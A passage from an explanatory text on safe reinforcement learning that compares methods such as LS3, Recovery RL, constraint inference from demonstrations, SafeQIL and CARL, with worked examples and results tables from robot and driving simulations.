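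Suppose 40% of the recorded runs through the early part of a task succeed, and the states there look much alike. With the simple labels, the classifier learns a value of 0.4, far below LS3's usual starting threshold of 0.8. With $\gamma_S=0.9$, the value $v$ settles where $v=0.4+0.6\times0.9\,v$, which gives 0.87, so the states count as safe. With $\gamma_S=0.3$, it would reach only 0.49. Wilcox and colleagues used 0.9 for the pushing and cable tasks and 0.3 for two simpler ones. A step straight into a crash still gets a label near 0, because the state after it doesn't resemble those in successful runs.

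LS3's planner works much like SAVED's, but looks only three to five steps ahead and keeps the estimated probability of a violation at or below 0.2. If no plan ends in the safe set, LS3 multiplies the threshold for belonging to that set by 0.8 and searches again. This keeps the robot moving but weakens the safe-set requirement when the robot is furthest from familiar states.

In the hardest simulated task, a robot had to push three blocks forward without knocking any off the table. It started with 500 demonstrations and 300 runs of random or unsafe behaviour. The comparisons included SACfD, the model-free method that starts from demonstrations, and AWAC, which first learns from fixed data and then keeps learning in the environment. The rates below are averages over training, and the last column gives their ratio.

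| Method | Success rate | Violation rate | Successes per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS3 | 64.8% | 10.7% | 6.1 |
| LS3 without the safe set | 36.6% | 12.2% | 3.0 |
| SACfD | 42.5% | 3.3% | 12.9 |
| SACfD with a recovery policy | 46.6% | 5.4% | 8.6 |
| AWAC | 0.6% | 13.8% | 0.04 |

LS3 succeeded most often, but it violated the constraint three times as often as SACfD. Wilcox and colleagues attribute this to the other methods succeeding less often and so spending less time near dangerous states. That can only be part of the reason, because SACfD also had fewer violations per success. In a task where a two-jointed arm had to reach around a forbidden zone, however, LS3 succeeded in 87% of runs and violated the constraint in 10%, compared with 50% and 15% for SACfD. Without the recursive labels, LS3 learned more slowly in the reaching task and did much worse at pushing.

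In the physical test, one arm of a da Vinci surgical robot held the end of a cable and had to guide it to a target without letting the cable or the arm touch an obstacle. This requires predicting how the rest of the cable will bend. In the 420 demonstrations, the arm lifted the cable well clear of the obstacle before heading for the target. LS3 also received 150 partly random runs. In three repetitions, LS3 soon found faster routes than the demonstrator's. SACfD, with or without a recovery policy, failed to learn the task and violated the constraint more often.

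### A critic trained on failures

The classifier for forbidden states in LS3 recognises a violation, but a car can be doomed well before it touches anything. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of a future violation for a given state and action. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the state $s_t$ violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The critic should satisfy

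$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation over recorded transitions. At a violation, the right-hand side is 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, it is the expected risk at the next step multiplied by the discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. Repeated updates thus propagate risk from a violation back to the decisions that led to it.

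Recovery RL uses the critic to choose between two policies. The task policy proposes an action that should earn reward, and the agent executes it only if the estimated risk is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. Otherwise a recovery policy, which learns to make the risk as small as possible, chooses the action:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon_{\text{risk}},\\ a_t^{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

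The threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ limits the discounted probability of a crash, so a collision counts for less the further ahead it is. In one navigation task, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.8 and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ was 0.3. A certain collision five steps ahead has a risk of $0.8^5\approx0.33$, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps the risk is 0.26, and the task policy stays in control. A collision with a probability of one half triggers the switch only when it is at most two steps ahead. Raising $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives earlier warnings, but if it is too high, the critic rates almost every state as risky and can no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

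The task policy also has to learn that some of its proposals never take effect. When it proposes turning right into a wall and the recovery policy turns left instead, Recovery RL stores the proposed right turn with the outcome of the left turn. Storing the left turn as the action would teach the task policy nothing about its own proposal, and it might keep repeating it. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

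The critic and the recovery policy train on recorded failures before the agent starts. The recordings don't have to show the task. For navigation, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent in various spots and steered it into the nearest obstacle. The six simulated tasks were:

- two navigation tasks among obstacles
- a maze
- a maze that the agent could perceive only through images
- lifting a red block out from among others without toppling any of them
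- the same lifting task with a second arm sweeping back and forth through the workspace.

They compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe methods, four of which had the same pretrained critic but used it to train a single policy for both reward and safety. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method on the ratio of successes to violations, with one added to each count. In the two lifting tasks, this held only when the recovery policy planned ahead with PETS. A model-free recovery policy did much worse there, perhaps because planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

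The ratio rewards balancing the two aims, but it doesn't limit violations. An agent with 9 successes and no violations scores 10, and so does one with 99 successes and 9 violations. The advantage also doesn't appear in every experiment. In the later pushing experiment by Wilcox and colleagues, adding a recovery policy of this kind to SACfD raised the violation rate from 3.3% to 5.4% and slightly raised the success rate.

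In the physical test, the da Vinci robot used an overhead camera to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The 6,000 recorded transitions included 649 violations. Over three runs, Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was about three times that of the better of two comparison methods, a Lagrangian method and an unconstrained agent.

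Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened.

| Task | Recorded transitions | Violating states among them | Later violations with the recovery policy in control (model-free / planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% / 86% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95% / 98% |
| Lifting with a moving arm nearby | 20,000 | 896 | 55% / 27% |
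| Image maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% / 58% |
| Physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% / not tested |

In the maze and the simpler lifting task, the critic usually gave a warning before an accident, but the recovery policy could not prevent it, sometimes because the warning came too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor at that point. This would not have helped on the physical robot, where every violation happened without a warning.

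Performance in the lifting task fell sharply without pretraining on failures, and much less when further updates were switched off during the task. Pretraining also worked well with 1,000 transitions instead of 20,000. If violations were equally common in the smaller set, it contained only about 18 violating states.

### Which rule explains the detour?

An expert who takes a detour is probably avoiding something. Constraint inference is a way to find the rule that would explain the detour, so it does not require recorded accidents.

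In a small grid, each move to a neighbouring square carries a penalty of 1. An expert starts at a2 and has to reach d2. The direct route through b2 and c2 takes three moves, but the expert takes five, going up, across the top and down again.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | expert | expert | expert | expert |
| **2** | start | ? | ? | goal |
| **1** | | | | |

The expert's route is as short as any permitted route whether b2, c2 or both are forbidden, so more demonstrations of the same route would not show which squares are dangerous. A robot that learns "avoid b2" and has to travel from c3 to c1 will drive straight through c2, which is an accident if c2 was the real danger. Watching the expert travel from c3 to c1 could show which square caused the original detour. If the expert also drives straight through, c2 is safe and b2 must have been the cause. *Active Constraint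 Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates the choice of which trip to watch by picking start and goal positions that should lead to the most informative demonstrations.

In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm, building on a method they had published the year before. They assume the expert obeys every constraint and minimises a known cost. Any lower-cost route the robot could physically follow between the same start and goal must then violate the unknown constraint. Their algorithm generates many such routes by random sampling, then searches for a forbidden region that contains at least one state from each of them and no state from the demonstrations.

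Usually many regions fit, so the algorithm classifies a state as safe only if none of them includes it, and as unsafe only if all of them do. In the grid, b2 and c2 would both remain "unsure". This is better than guessing because a cautious planner can avoid unsure states.

Knowing the shape of the region allows stronger conclusions. For example, if the permitted positions of a robot arm form a box, every point between two demonstrated positions along one axis is also permitted. Chou and colleagues used seven synthetic demonstrations to learn limits on the position and angle of a seven-jointed arm. The algorithm was right about every state it classified as safe or unsafe. They also recorded five human demonstrations in virtual reality. People don't move optimally, so only routes at least 10% better than the demonstration on the task's objective counted as evidence. The resulting forbidden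 region was slightly too large.

The guarantee depends on an adequate description of the unsafe region. If the region consists of three boxes and the algorithm allows only two, it may classify unsafe states as safe. The algorithm cannot determine the right number from the demonstrations, because they may never have come near one of the boxes. In most of the experiments, Chou and colleagues also chose demonstrations that were informative about the constraint. Random demonstrations worked in a further test, but the algorithm needed more of them.

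### Constraints as a learning problem

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning extends the idea to rules without a known shape. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes it as alternating between two steps. The first trains a policy to maximize reward under the current guess at the constraint. The second trains a classifier to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits, and the classifier becomes the new constraint. In the grid, the policy first drives straight through the middle. The classifier then marks b2 and c2 as suspicious, and the next policy goes around them.

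Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which safety costs can explain an expert's behaviour. They calculate each action's reward advantage, which is the extra reward an agent would collect by taking the action once and then following the expert, compared with following the expert throughout. If an action has a positive advantage and the expert never takes it, it must have a higher safety cost than the expert's own behaviour, because otherwise the expert could have earned more reward without a higher safety cost. An unused action without a positive advantage needs no extra safety cost, since low reward already explains why the expert avoids it. The inferred costs would therefore not show that a cliff is dangerous if no profitable route passes it.

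Their analysis assumes that the learner can sample the expert's choice in any state, which provides more information than recorded runs. An expert placed in b2 would turn aside if c2 were forbidden, and drive straight if b2 were forbidden but c2 were not. But putting the expert in b2 to see which they do may cause the accident.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, don't try to recover the rule. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a network to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The agent then in effect learns from the mixed reward

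$$R(s,a)=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+(1-\phi(s))\log\phi(s).$$

A task reward of 1 is worth about 0.15 in a state with $\phi=0.5$, and about −2 where $\phi=0.1$. SafeQIL also caps the value of actions in unfamiliar states at the value of a similar demonstrated state. This cap favours actions that lead back to familiar states.

The tests used four simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, in which a simple robot or a car moves among hazards. A person recorded 40 runs of each task by keyboard, all without any safety cost. The table gives average reward and average cost per episode over three training runs. VICRL infers a probability distribution over possible constraints, SAC-GAIL only imitates, and SAC maximises reward without regard to safety.

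| Task | Human: reward / cost | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 |
| Circle within a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 |

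SafeQIL's cost was between 30% and 92% lower than SAC's in every task. Its average cost was also lower than that of ICRL, an earlier inverse constrained method, in both configurations that Papadopoulos and Vouros tested. But SafeQIL did poorly compared with the human demonstrator, who earned more reward and incurred zero cost in three of the four tasks. Of the learned policies, only VICRL's in the circle task would have met the cost budget of 25 per episode used in the OmniSafe experiments.

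When Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations, nearly all methods generally performed worse as the number of demonstrations grew. They suspect that the person's driving style changed between recording sessions, so the larger sets contained conflicting actions for similar situations. In the goal task, removing SafeQIL's penalty for unfamiliar states raised the average cost from 34 to 45. Removing the cap on values lowered the average cost slightly, to 29, but the cost varied far more between training runs.

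### What the data must contain

All these methods avoid some dangerous trial and error, but they need very different things in exchange.

| Method | Successful runs | Recorded failures | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LS3 | 50 to 500 | yes, up to 300 unsafe or random runs | tests for success and violation on real images |
| Recovery RL | none in most tasks | yes, 363 to 3,466 violating states | a signal when a violation happens |
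| Chou and colleagues | 2 to 7 in the main tests | none | the expert's cost function and a simulator or model |
| SafeQIL | 40 | none | the task reward and further practice in the environment |

Failures are easy to record when they are slow bumps against a plastic obstacle, but nobody can stage a few hundred examples of a car hitting a pedestrian. Those examples would have to come from a simulator, past accidents or milder events such as hard braking, and each source introduces its own error. Past accidents, for instance, may cluster in a few kinds of situation, while Thananjeyan and colleagues recommend recordings that violate the constraint in many different ways.

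Some methods that learn from expert behaviour only postpone the need for unsafe data. SafeQIL starts without examples of failure but then practises in the environment, where it can fail many times. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) note in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* that inverse constrained methods usually explore in this way. A leading alternative learns only from fixed data, but still needs recordings from policies that may break the rule.

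Their own algorithm, CF-KKT, trains a dynamics model on the expert's runs and uses it to generate nearby routes with higher reward. As in the work of Chou and colleagues, it treats these imagined routes as evidence of a constraint, so nobody has to drive them. It also uses the mathematical conditions for a constrained optimum, which imply that a boundary probably lies where a small shift in the expert's path would have earned more reward. In simulated control tasks, CF-KKT recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods for fixed data and led to safer policies. It still needs near-optimal experts, and the model was trained only on safe driving, so its predictions are most reliable close to the demonstrated routes.

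### On a road with less grip

A change in the dynamics affects these methods differently. LS3 has the same weakness as SAVED, and black ice may not even change how a bend looks to the camera. A single image also doesn't show speed, so Wilcox and colleagues gave the reaching arm several consecutive frames.

The safety critic in Recovery RL estimates risk under the dynamics and recovery policy it was trained with. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 10 metres per second. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, it needs about 8.5 metres to stop, so a critic trained on dry road correctly estimates little risk at 12 metres. If the coefficient drops to 0.3, the car needs 17 metres, and even with full braking from 12 metres it hits the wall at more than 5 metres per second. As with SAVED, the data that would correct the critic's low risk estimate include the collision itself.

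A rule such as "do not touch the wall" holds on any surface, and a planner given the right friction can work out that it must brake earlier on a slippery one. But a rule inferred from demonstrations may only describe the road where they were recorded. If experts on a dry road never take a bend faster than 10.8 metres per second, a learner may adopt that speed as the limit, although on ice the car slides at 7.7. If the experts instead drove on ice and the learner assumes a dry road, it will conclude that they could have gone faster and infer a speed limit that no one had imposed.

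How the learner represents the rule also matters. Yue and colleagues compared explicit constraints with a simpler method that adds a learned penalty to the reward. The simpler method has a lower upper bound on the number of samples it needs, by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9. But the penalty is only as large as the original environment required, so it can be too small in a new one. For example, if a dangerous route has a reward of 2 and a safe one has a reward of 1, a penalty of 1.1 lowers the dangerous route to 0.9 and makes the safe route better. If a tailwind in the new environment raises the dangerous route's reward to 2.1 and lowers the safe route's to 0.9, the dangerous route is better again, with 1.0 after the penalty, whereas an explicit ban on the dangerous state would still rule it out.

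They confirmed this in four small grid worlds. In the target environments, the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. The learned penalties led to unsafe policies, while the policies with explicit constraints ended with no safety cost. Their proof covers only strict bans, and only actions that are both forbidden and tempting in both environments. If the constraint allows some safety cost, the guarantee no longer holds. It also doesn't extend to a danger that exists only in the target environment, because the expert never had to avoid it.

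## Learning uncertainty from many simulators and acting cautiously

CARL (Cautious Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning) trains one dynamics model in many simulators with different physical properties, so that in a new environment the model predicts a range of outcomes for each plan. The planner then gives extra weight to the bad outcomes. Zhang and colleagues modelled the method on how people drive a rental car. Drivers have usually driven enough other cars to know how much cars vary, so they take corners slowly and wide until the rental becomes familiar. A model trained at many levels of friction can at least predict that a car might slide, which a safety critic trained only on dry roads has no basis for predicting.

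### Free failures first, costly failures later

Zhang and colleagues call the problem safety-critical adaptation and divide it into two phases, pretraining and adaptation. During pretraining, the agent practises in source environments where a catastrophe does no harm. In most of the paper's tasks, the episode continues after a catastrophe, so the agent sees what follows. During adaptation, the agent enters a target environment where a catastrophe ends the episode immediately. A good agent collects a high reward there, learns quickly and has few catastrophes.

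Each environment has a hidden parameter $z$, such as the width of the car, that affects both how the car moves and which states are dangerous. If the centre of the car is 0.06 from the kerb, a car of width 0.1 clears it by 0.01, while a car of width 0.15 touches it. The agent never observes $z$, and its value in the target environment usually lies outside the range the agent trained on.

### Pretraining without knowing the car

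The agent begins by acting at random in one source environment. Before each later episode, the simulator draws a new $z$ and the ensemble trains again on the data from all the environments so far. The agent then plans as PETS does, for the highest average reward and without caution. It records every transition and labels whether the new state was catastrophic. Besides predicting the next state, each network now estimates the probability of a catastrophe.

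Since $z$ is not an input, the same input can have different outcomes in the data. For example, the same steering can take a narrow car past a corner but put a wide car on the kerb. No single prediction fits both cases, so the model has to spread its predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the model one fixed sequence of actions at several stages of pretraining and comparing its predictions with the true paths of cars of different widths. The spread of the predicted paths gradually came to match that of the true paths, and the predicted probability of catastrophe rose towards the edge of the road. This does not prove that all of the spread is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that new data could remove.

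The catastrophe predictor learns from failures that occur while the agent pursues reward without caution. Most of these failures may come from the first few episodes. In *caution params*, a blog post that reran CARL on balancing a pole on a cart, the agent stopped having catastrophes early in pretraining. The later *Simulation Distillation* (2026) collects failures deliberately. It trains an expert policy in simulation, saves half-trained versions of it, and uses them to generate mistakes and recoveries for training its world model.

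### Two ways to score a plan

PETS scores an action sequence $A$ by simulating $N$ particles and averaging their returns $r^1,\dots,r^N$. CARL has two versions, both of which change this score during adaptation.

The first version, reward-based caution, counts only the worst outcomes:

$$R_\gamma(A)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,r^i\le v_{100-\gamma}} r^i .$$

Here $\gamma$ is a caution level between 0 and 100, not the discount factor, and $v_k$ is the $k$th percentile of the $N$ returns. The score is the ordinary average when $\gamma=0$ and uses only the worst half of the returns when $\gamma=50$, the value in all the experiments. Dividing by $N$ rather than by the number of particles kept makes the score smaller than a true average, but doesn't affect the ranking because it scales every plan's score by the same factor.

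The second version subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes:

$$R_\lambda(A)=R(A)-\lambda\, g(A),\qquad g(A)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E}\mathbb{1}\big[c_j(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})>0.5\big].$$

$R(A)$ is the ordinary average, $T$ is the number of steps in the plan, $E$ is the number of networks and $c_j$ is the probability of catastrophe according to network $j$. In effect, $g(A)$ adds up the share of networks that predict a catastrophe at each planned step. It can exceed 1 if the plan stays in danger for several steps, so it is a measure of risk rather than a true probability.

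Suppose a car can take a corner fast or slowly, and the planner simulates ten particles for each plan. The fast plan usually gets a higher reward, but in three of the ten simulations the car catches on the edge of the road and loses time.

- Fast: 10, 20, 30, 84, 86, 88, 90, 92, 94, 96
- Slow: 51, 53, 55, 57, 59, 61, 63, 65, 67, 69

Suppose also that two of the five networks predict that the fast plan will touch the kerb at one step, and none predicts this for the slow plan. Then $g=0.4$ for the fast plan and 0 for the slow one.

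| Plan | Average return | Average of the worst five | Average return minus penalty, $\lambda=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | **69** | 46 | 49 |
| Slow | 60 | **55** | **60** |

An ordinary planner chooses the fast plan, but both forms of caution reverse this choice. The formula for $R_\gamma$ gives half the values in the third column, 23 for the fast plan and 27.5 for the other, so the ranking is the same. At the milder setting of $\gamma=30$, the fast plan still leads by 58.3 to 57, but at $\gamma=40$ it trails by 53 to 56. The penalty reverses the order once $\lambda$ exceeds 22.5.

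The two versions differ most when danger doesn't reduce the reward. If the car could scrape along the kerb without losing time, all ten returns of the fast plan would be high, and an agent using reward-based caution would choose it. The penalty would still rule it out, because the catastrophe labels are separate from the reward. But someone has to provide those labels for every state the agent visits in pretraining, whereas reward-based caution needs only the reward.

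Scoring by the worst half is also only mildly cautious. A plan's 5% chance of losing 100 points counts as a loss of 5 in the ordinary average and 10 in the average of the worst half. Raising $\gamma$ to 90 makes it count as 50, but with 20 particles the score then depends on only two of them. The accident may also be missing from all 20, as in SAVED's test.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average of the worst outcomes. EPOpt, an earlier method, used it to train a policy in simulation, whereas CARL uses it to choose actions in the target environment. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) applies the measure repeatedly along the plan rather than once to the total outcome. One of its planners, unlike CARL, has guaranteed limits on its estimation error, which depend on the risk level, the number of branches and the planning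 horizon.

### A penalty that works like a ban

Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10,000 times the number of networks, so each vote for a catastrophe subtracts 10,000 points from a plan's score, far more than the 100-point bonus for completing the turn. The planner therefore picks the plan with the fewest votes and uses reward only to break ties. In the example above, the fast plan would score −19,931.

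SAVED can accept a plan even when one network in five predicts a collision, whereas CARL avoids such a plan whenever it can find one that no network votes against. But CARL only ranks plans and, unlike SAVED, has no rule for rejecting them. If every available plan has votes against it, CARL carries out the one with the fewest, even if all five networks predict a collision.

### Learning the new car

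In the target environment, the agent plans with one of the cautious scores and uses the results to update the dynamics model. As the model's predictions improve, their range narrows, so the worst half of the predicted outcomes moves closer to the average. The networks should also produce fewer false alarms. The agent can therefore become less cautious without a preset schedule.

This step matters because a pretrained model can fail completely after a change that isn't visible. In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026), a robot planning with a frozen model succeeded in about 87% of runs on a task with a box, but only 3% after a change in friction. In simulation, shifting the box's centre of mass reduced the success rate from 85% to zero. Adapting the model with a few examples restored most of the lost performance.

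CARL mixes the new data with all the data from pretraining, which Zhang and colleagues found made adaptation more stable. The disadvantage is that the new data are a very small share of the mix. The driving agent has completed about 100 episodes before it meets the target car, so its first target episode is about 1% of the total. After ten target episodes, the share is still below 9%, and it is lower in time steps because collisions cut episodes short.

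The published procedure also updates only the dynamics model at this stage, and *caution params* describes the catastrophe predictor as fixed after pretraining. If the predictor is fixed, an agent can learn how a wide car moves while still judging danger by the widths it trained on. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses a similar problem by using the world model's recent prediction errors to correct a learned safety estimate during deployment. On a simulated robot arm whose observations no longer matched the model, the corrected estimate led to far fewer failures than the same kind of estimate without correction.

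### Four simulated targets

Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on four tasks. In the first, a cart has to keep a pole upright. The second uses the half-cheetah, the simulated running robot from the PETS experiments, with one joint disabled. The third is the right turn in Duckietown, a driving simulator. In the fourth, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom rotates two balls in its palm.

| Task | Training range | Test values | Catastrophe |
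|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole: pole length | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | pole falls below the cart, or cart leaves the rail |
| Half-cheetah: disabled joint | a random joint, never the front foot | front foot | head touches the floor |
| Driving: car width | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075, 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175, 0.2 | car touches the edge of the road |
| Robot hand: ball size | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255, 0.0265, 0.0275, 0.028, 0.0285, 0.029 | a ball falls |

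The hardest targets exceed the training range by very different amounts. The longest pole is about three times the training limit, the widest car is twice the limit, and the largest ball is only 7% over it.

Pretraining took 50 planned episodes for the pole, 100 each for the half-cheetah and the car, and 3,000 for the hand. PETS couldn't solve the hand task, so CARL used a stronger planner for it, PDDM, with three deterministic networks. A dropped ball also ended the episode in pretraining.

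The most informative comparison is with an ordinary planner that had the same pretraining and fine-tuning as CARL but always maximised average reward. The other two baselines were model-free. RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) trains a policy against an opponent that disturbs it, and received 2 or 20 times as many pretraining episodes as CARL. PPO-MAML trains a policy to adapt after a few updates, and received 1,500 times as many episodes as CARL. Neither learned the hand task stably, and PPO-MAML also failed to train on driving.

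Each method ran with ten random seeds. Adaptation lasted ten episodes, or 15 rounds of 35 attempts for the hand. The main measure was the highest reward in any episode so far, averaged over the seeds. An agent that completes the turn once and crashes nine times can score as well on this measure as one that completes it every time, so the number of catastrophes matters just as much. The absolute catastrophe counts are hard to interpret, however, because the main text describes ten adaptation episodes for the first three tasks, while an appendix caption describes six rounds of five test runs for the pole and the car.

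### Where caution helped

The catastrophe penalty worked best in the driving task. As the cars got wider, it generally prevented more collisions than any other method. At a width of 0.2, it was the only method that completed the turn, and its collision rate fell during adaptation, while the others hit the edge in nearly every episode. Zhang and colleagues also compared planning with and without the penalty, starting from the same moment with the same network weights. The cautious car drove more slowly and took a wider line, while the car without the penalty clipped the corner. Sometimes the cautious car swung out very wide, reversed and then completed the turn.

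Success at a car width of 0.2 required more than accurate predictions within the training range. The widest training car extends 0.05 to each side of its centre and the test car extends 0.1, so a path that is safe for every training car can still put the test car on the kerb. The networks must have predicted danger at distances from the edge where no training car could touch it, left a useful margin by chance, or learned enough from the first few episodes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

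With the front foot of the half-cheetah disabled, planning with the catastrophe penalty earned a reward of about 1,400 and caused the fewest head contacts. The ordinary planner and the longer-trained version of RARL earned nearly 1,200, although RARL had a catastrophe in every episode. In the hand task, planning with the penalty dropped fewer balls than ordinary planning at all six sizes and earned more reward at five of them.

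The results for the pole are much less encouraging. At lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly all methods had a catastrophe in almost every episode. At 2.5, both versions of CARL achieved a maximum reward above 70 and no other method improved much, but CARL did so mainly by delaying the fall. Delaying the fall helps if a fall only means a few seconds of lost reward, but not if it could injure someone.

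Inside the training range, planning with the penalty earned slightly less reward than the competing methods on the pole and driving tasks. This is expected because caution makes routes slower or wider and helps little when the planner already predicts well.

Reward-based caution was less reliable. On the half-cheetah it reached only about 750, well below the ordinary planner. A likely reason is that touching the floor didn't end the episode in pretraining, so the predicted rewards didn't reflect all the reward a contact would lose in the target. In the hand task, it matched the ordinary planner's reward inside the training range, earned less outside it and dropped the balls more often overall. The same reason can't explain that result, because a drop brought a large negative reward and ended the episode in pretraining too. With only three deterministic networks, the planner may have had too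 few distinct outcomes for the worst half to be useful.

CARL did less well when Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) used it as a baseline in *MESA*, on five simulated tasks with five seeds each. It did best of all the methods on one navigation task and made little progress on another. On a half-cheetah and a four-legged robot with disabled joints, it mostly met the constraints, but largely because it made so little progress on the task. Luo and colleagues attribute this to CARL's planner. They adapted their half-cheetah task from the original CARL experiments, so CARL's strong result in those experiments probably depends on details of the implementation or tuning.

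Their own method extends the safety critic from Recovery RL to environments with different dynamics. It trains the critic on recorded failures from several source environments, so that a few updates on a small set of recordings from the target can adjust it. This cut violations during later learning by up to half. But the recordings from the target must also contain failures, whereas CARL needs none from the target before it starts. For the half-cheetah, the recordings contained about 2,400 violations in 40,000 transitions. A quarter of that data worked nearly as well, but it would still include about 600 violations if they were equally common in the smaller set.

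### How cautious should the planner be?

Zhang and colleagues chose $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the voting threshold of 0.5 by hand. They varied only the threshold, and found that a lower one, which makes each network more likely to predict a catastrophe, didn't always make the agent safer. With a threshold of 0.25 in the driving task, the car often didn't turn, and sometimes hit a different edge of the road it had never encountered in training. A threshold of 0.75 caused the most collisions with wide cars, but gave the best results inside the training range on the pole and driving tasks. The right threshold therefore depends on how different the target is from the training environments, which the designer may not know beforehand.

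The rerun in *caution params* varied the other two settings. At a pole length of 1, runs with the catastrophe penalty had at most one catastrophe, and the run with twice the original penalty had none. At 1.5, every setting led to a catastrophe in every episode, except for reward-based caution with $\gamma=70$, which avoided one in the last episode. At 2, no setting helped. Each setting ran only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. Doubling or halving a penalty that already far exceeds any possible reward should also change very few decisions.

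An alternative is to let the agent adjust its own caution. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a multiple $\kappa$ of the model's uncertainty to the predicted safety cost. After each episode they update the multiple by

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where $J_C$ is the cost the agent actually incurred, $d$ is the cost budget and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after going over budget and less cautious after staying under it.

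In 100 small random grid worlds, the agent never broke the constraint during training, while every fixed value of $\kappa$ led to violations. On a half-cheetah with a speed limit, it broke the limit in fewer than 2 of 100 training episodes on average. A Lagrangian version of PPO needed ten times as many episodes to reach a similar reward, and broke the limit in about 108 of those 1,000. A fixed $\kappa$ was rarely a good choice in the larger tasks, because low values caused violations and the highest often prevented the agent from learning the task.

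Ma and colleagues also proved that if the added penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error, any policy that meets the budget in the model also meets it in reality. But a penalty that large can rule out every policy, so the practical version uses a rough estimate of uncertainty and loses the guarantee. The feedback rule also makes the agent more cautious only after it has exceeded the budget. In a racing game where the car was never supposed to skid, it skidded in about 93 of 200 training episodes. Skids are acceptable in a game, but in a task where a single violation would be catastrophic, the agent's initial level of caution must be high enough to prevent one.

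### Caution about the right thing

Many later planners penalise uncertainty itself, without predicting catastrophes. This can backfire when the uncertain places are not the dangerous ones. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot that moves among fixed and moving obstacles and can't observe everything around it. Wang varied only the risk penalty, keeping the planner and dynamics model fixed.

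| Risk penalty | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Disagreement between the networks' predictions | 34% |
| Predicted collision, learned from labelled collisions | 14% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle, from predicted laser readings | 1% |

The networks' disagreement was almost unrelated to how close the robot was to a collision. Penalising disagreement steered the robot towards predictable places, which included narrow corridors with moving obstacles. The rise from 26% to 34% could be partly chance, since with 200 episodes per setting it is less than two standard errors if the episodes are independent. The gap between 34% and 14% is much too large to be explained by chance. The result supports CARL's decision to learn from labelled catastrophes, although it comes from a single simulated environment. Wang expects penalties on disagreement to work better where the agent observes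 everything and the dynamics are smooth.

A penalty on disagreement did help on a simulated racetrack. In *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026) penalise plans when an ensemble's predictions of their future reward disagree. The car covered 38 miles per incident with the penalty and about 8 without it. Disagreement about reward may be a better warning than disagreement about the next state, because a car that leaves the track loses most of its future reward.

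Like CARL, their method pretrains in simulation, plans cautiously, and fine-tunes on a mixture of old and new data. But it gives new data far more weight, gradually raising its share to half of each training batch. It also gives the model a label identifying the simulator or car each recording came from. Removing that label raised failures in simulation from 11 to 29.

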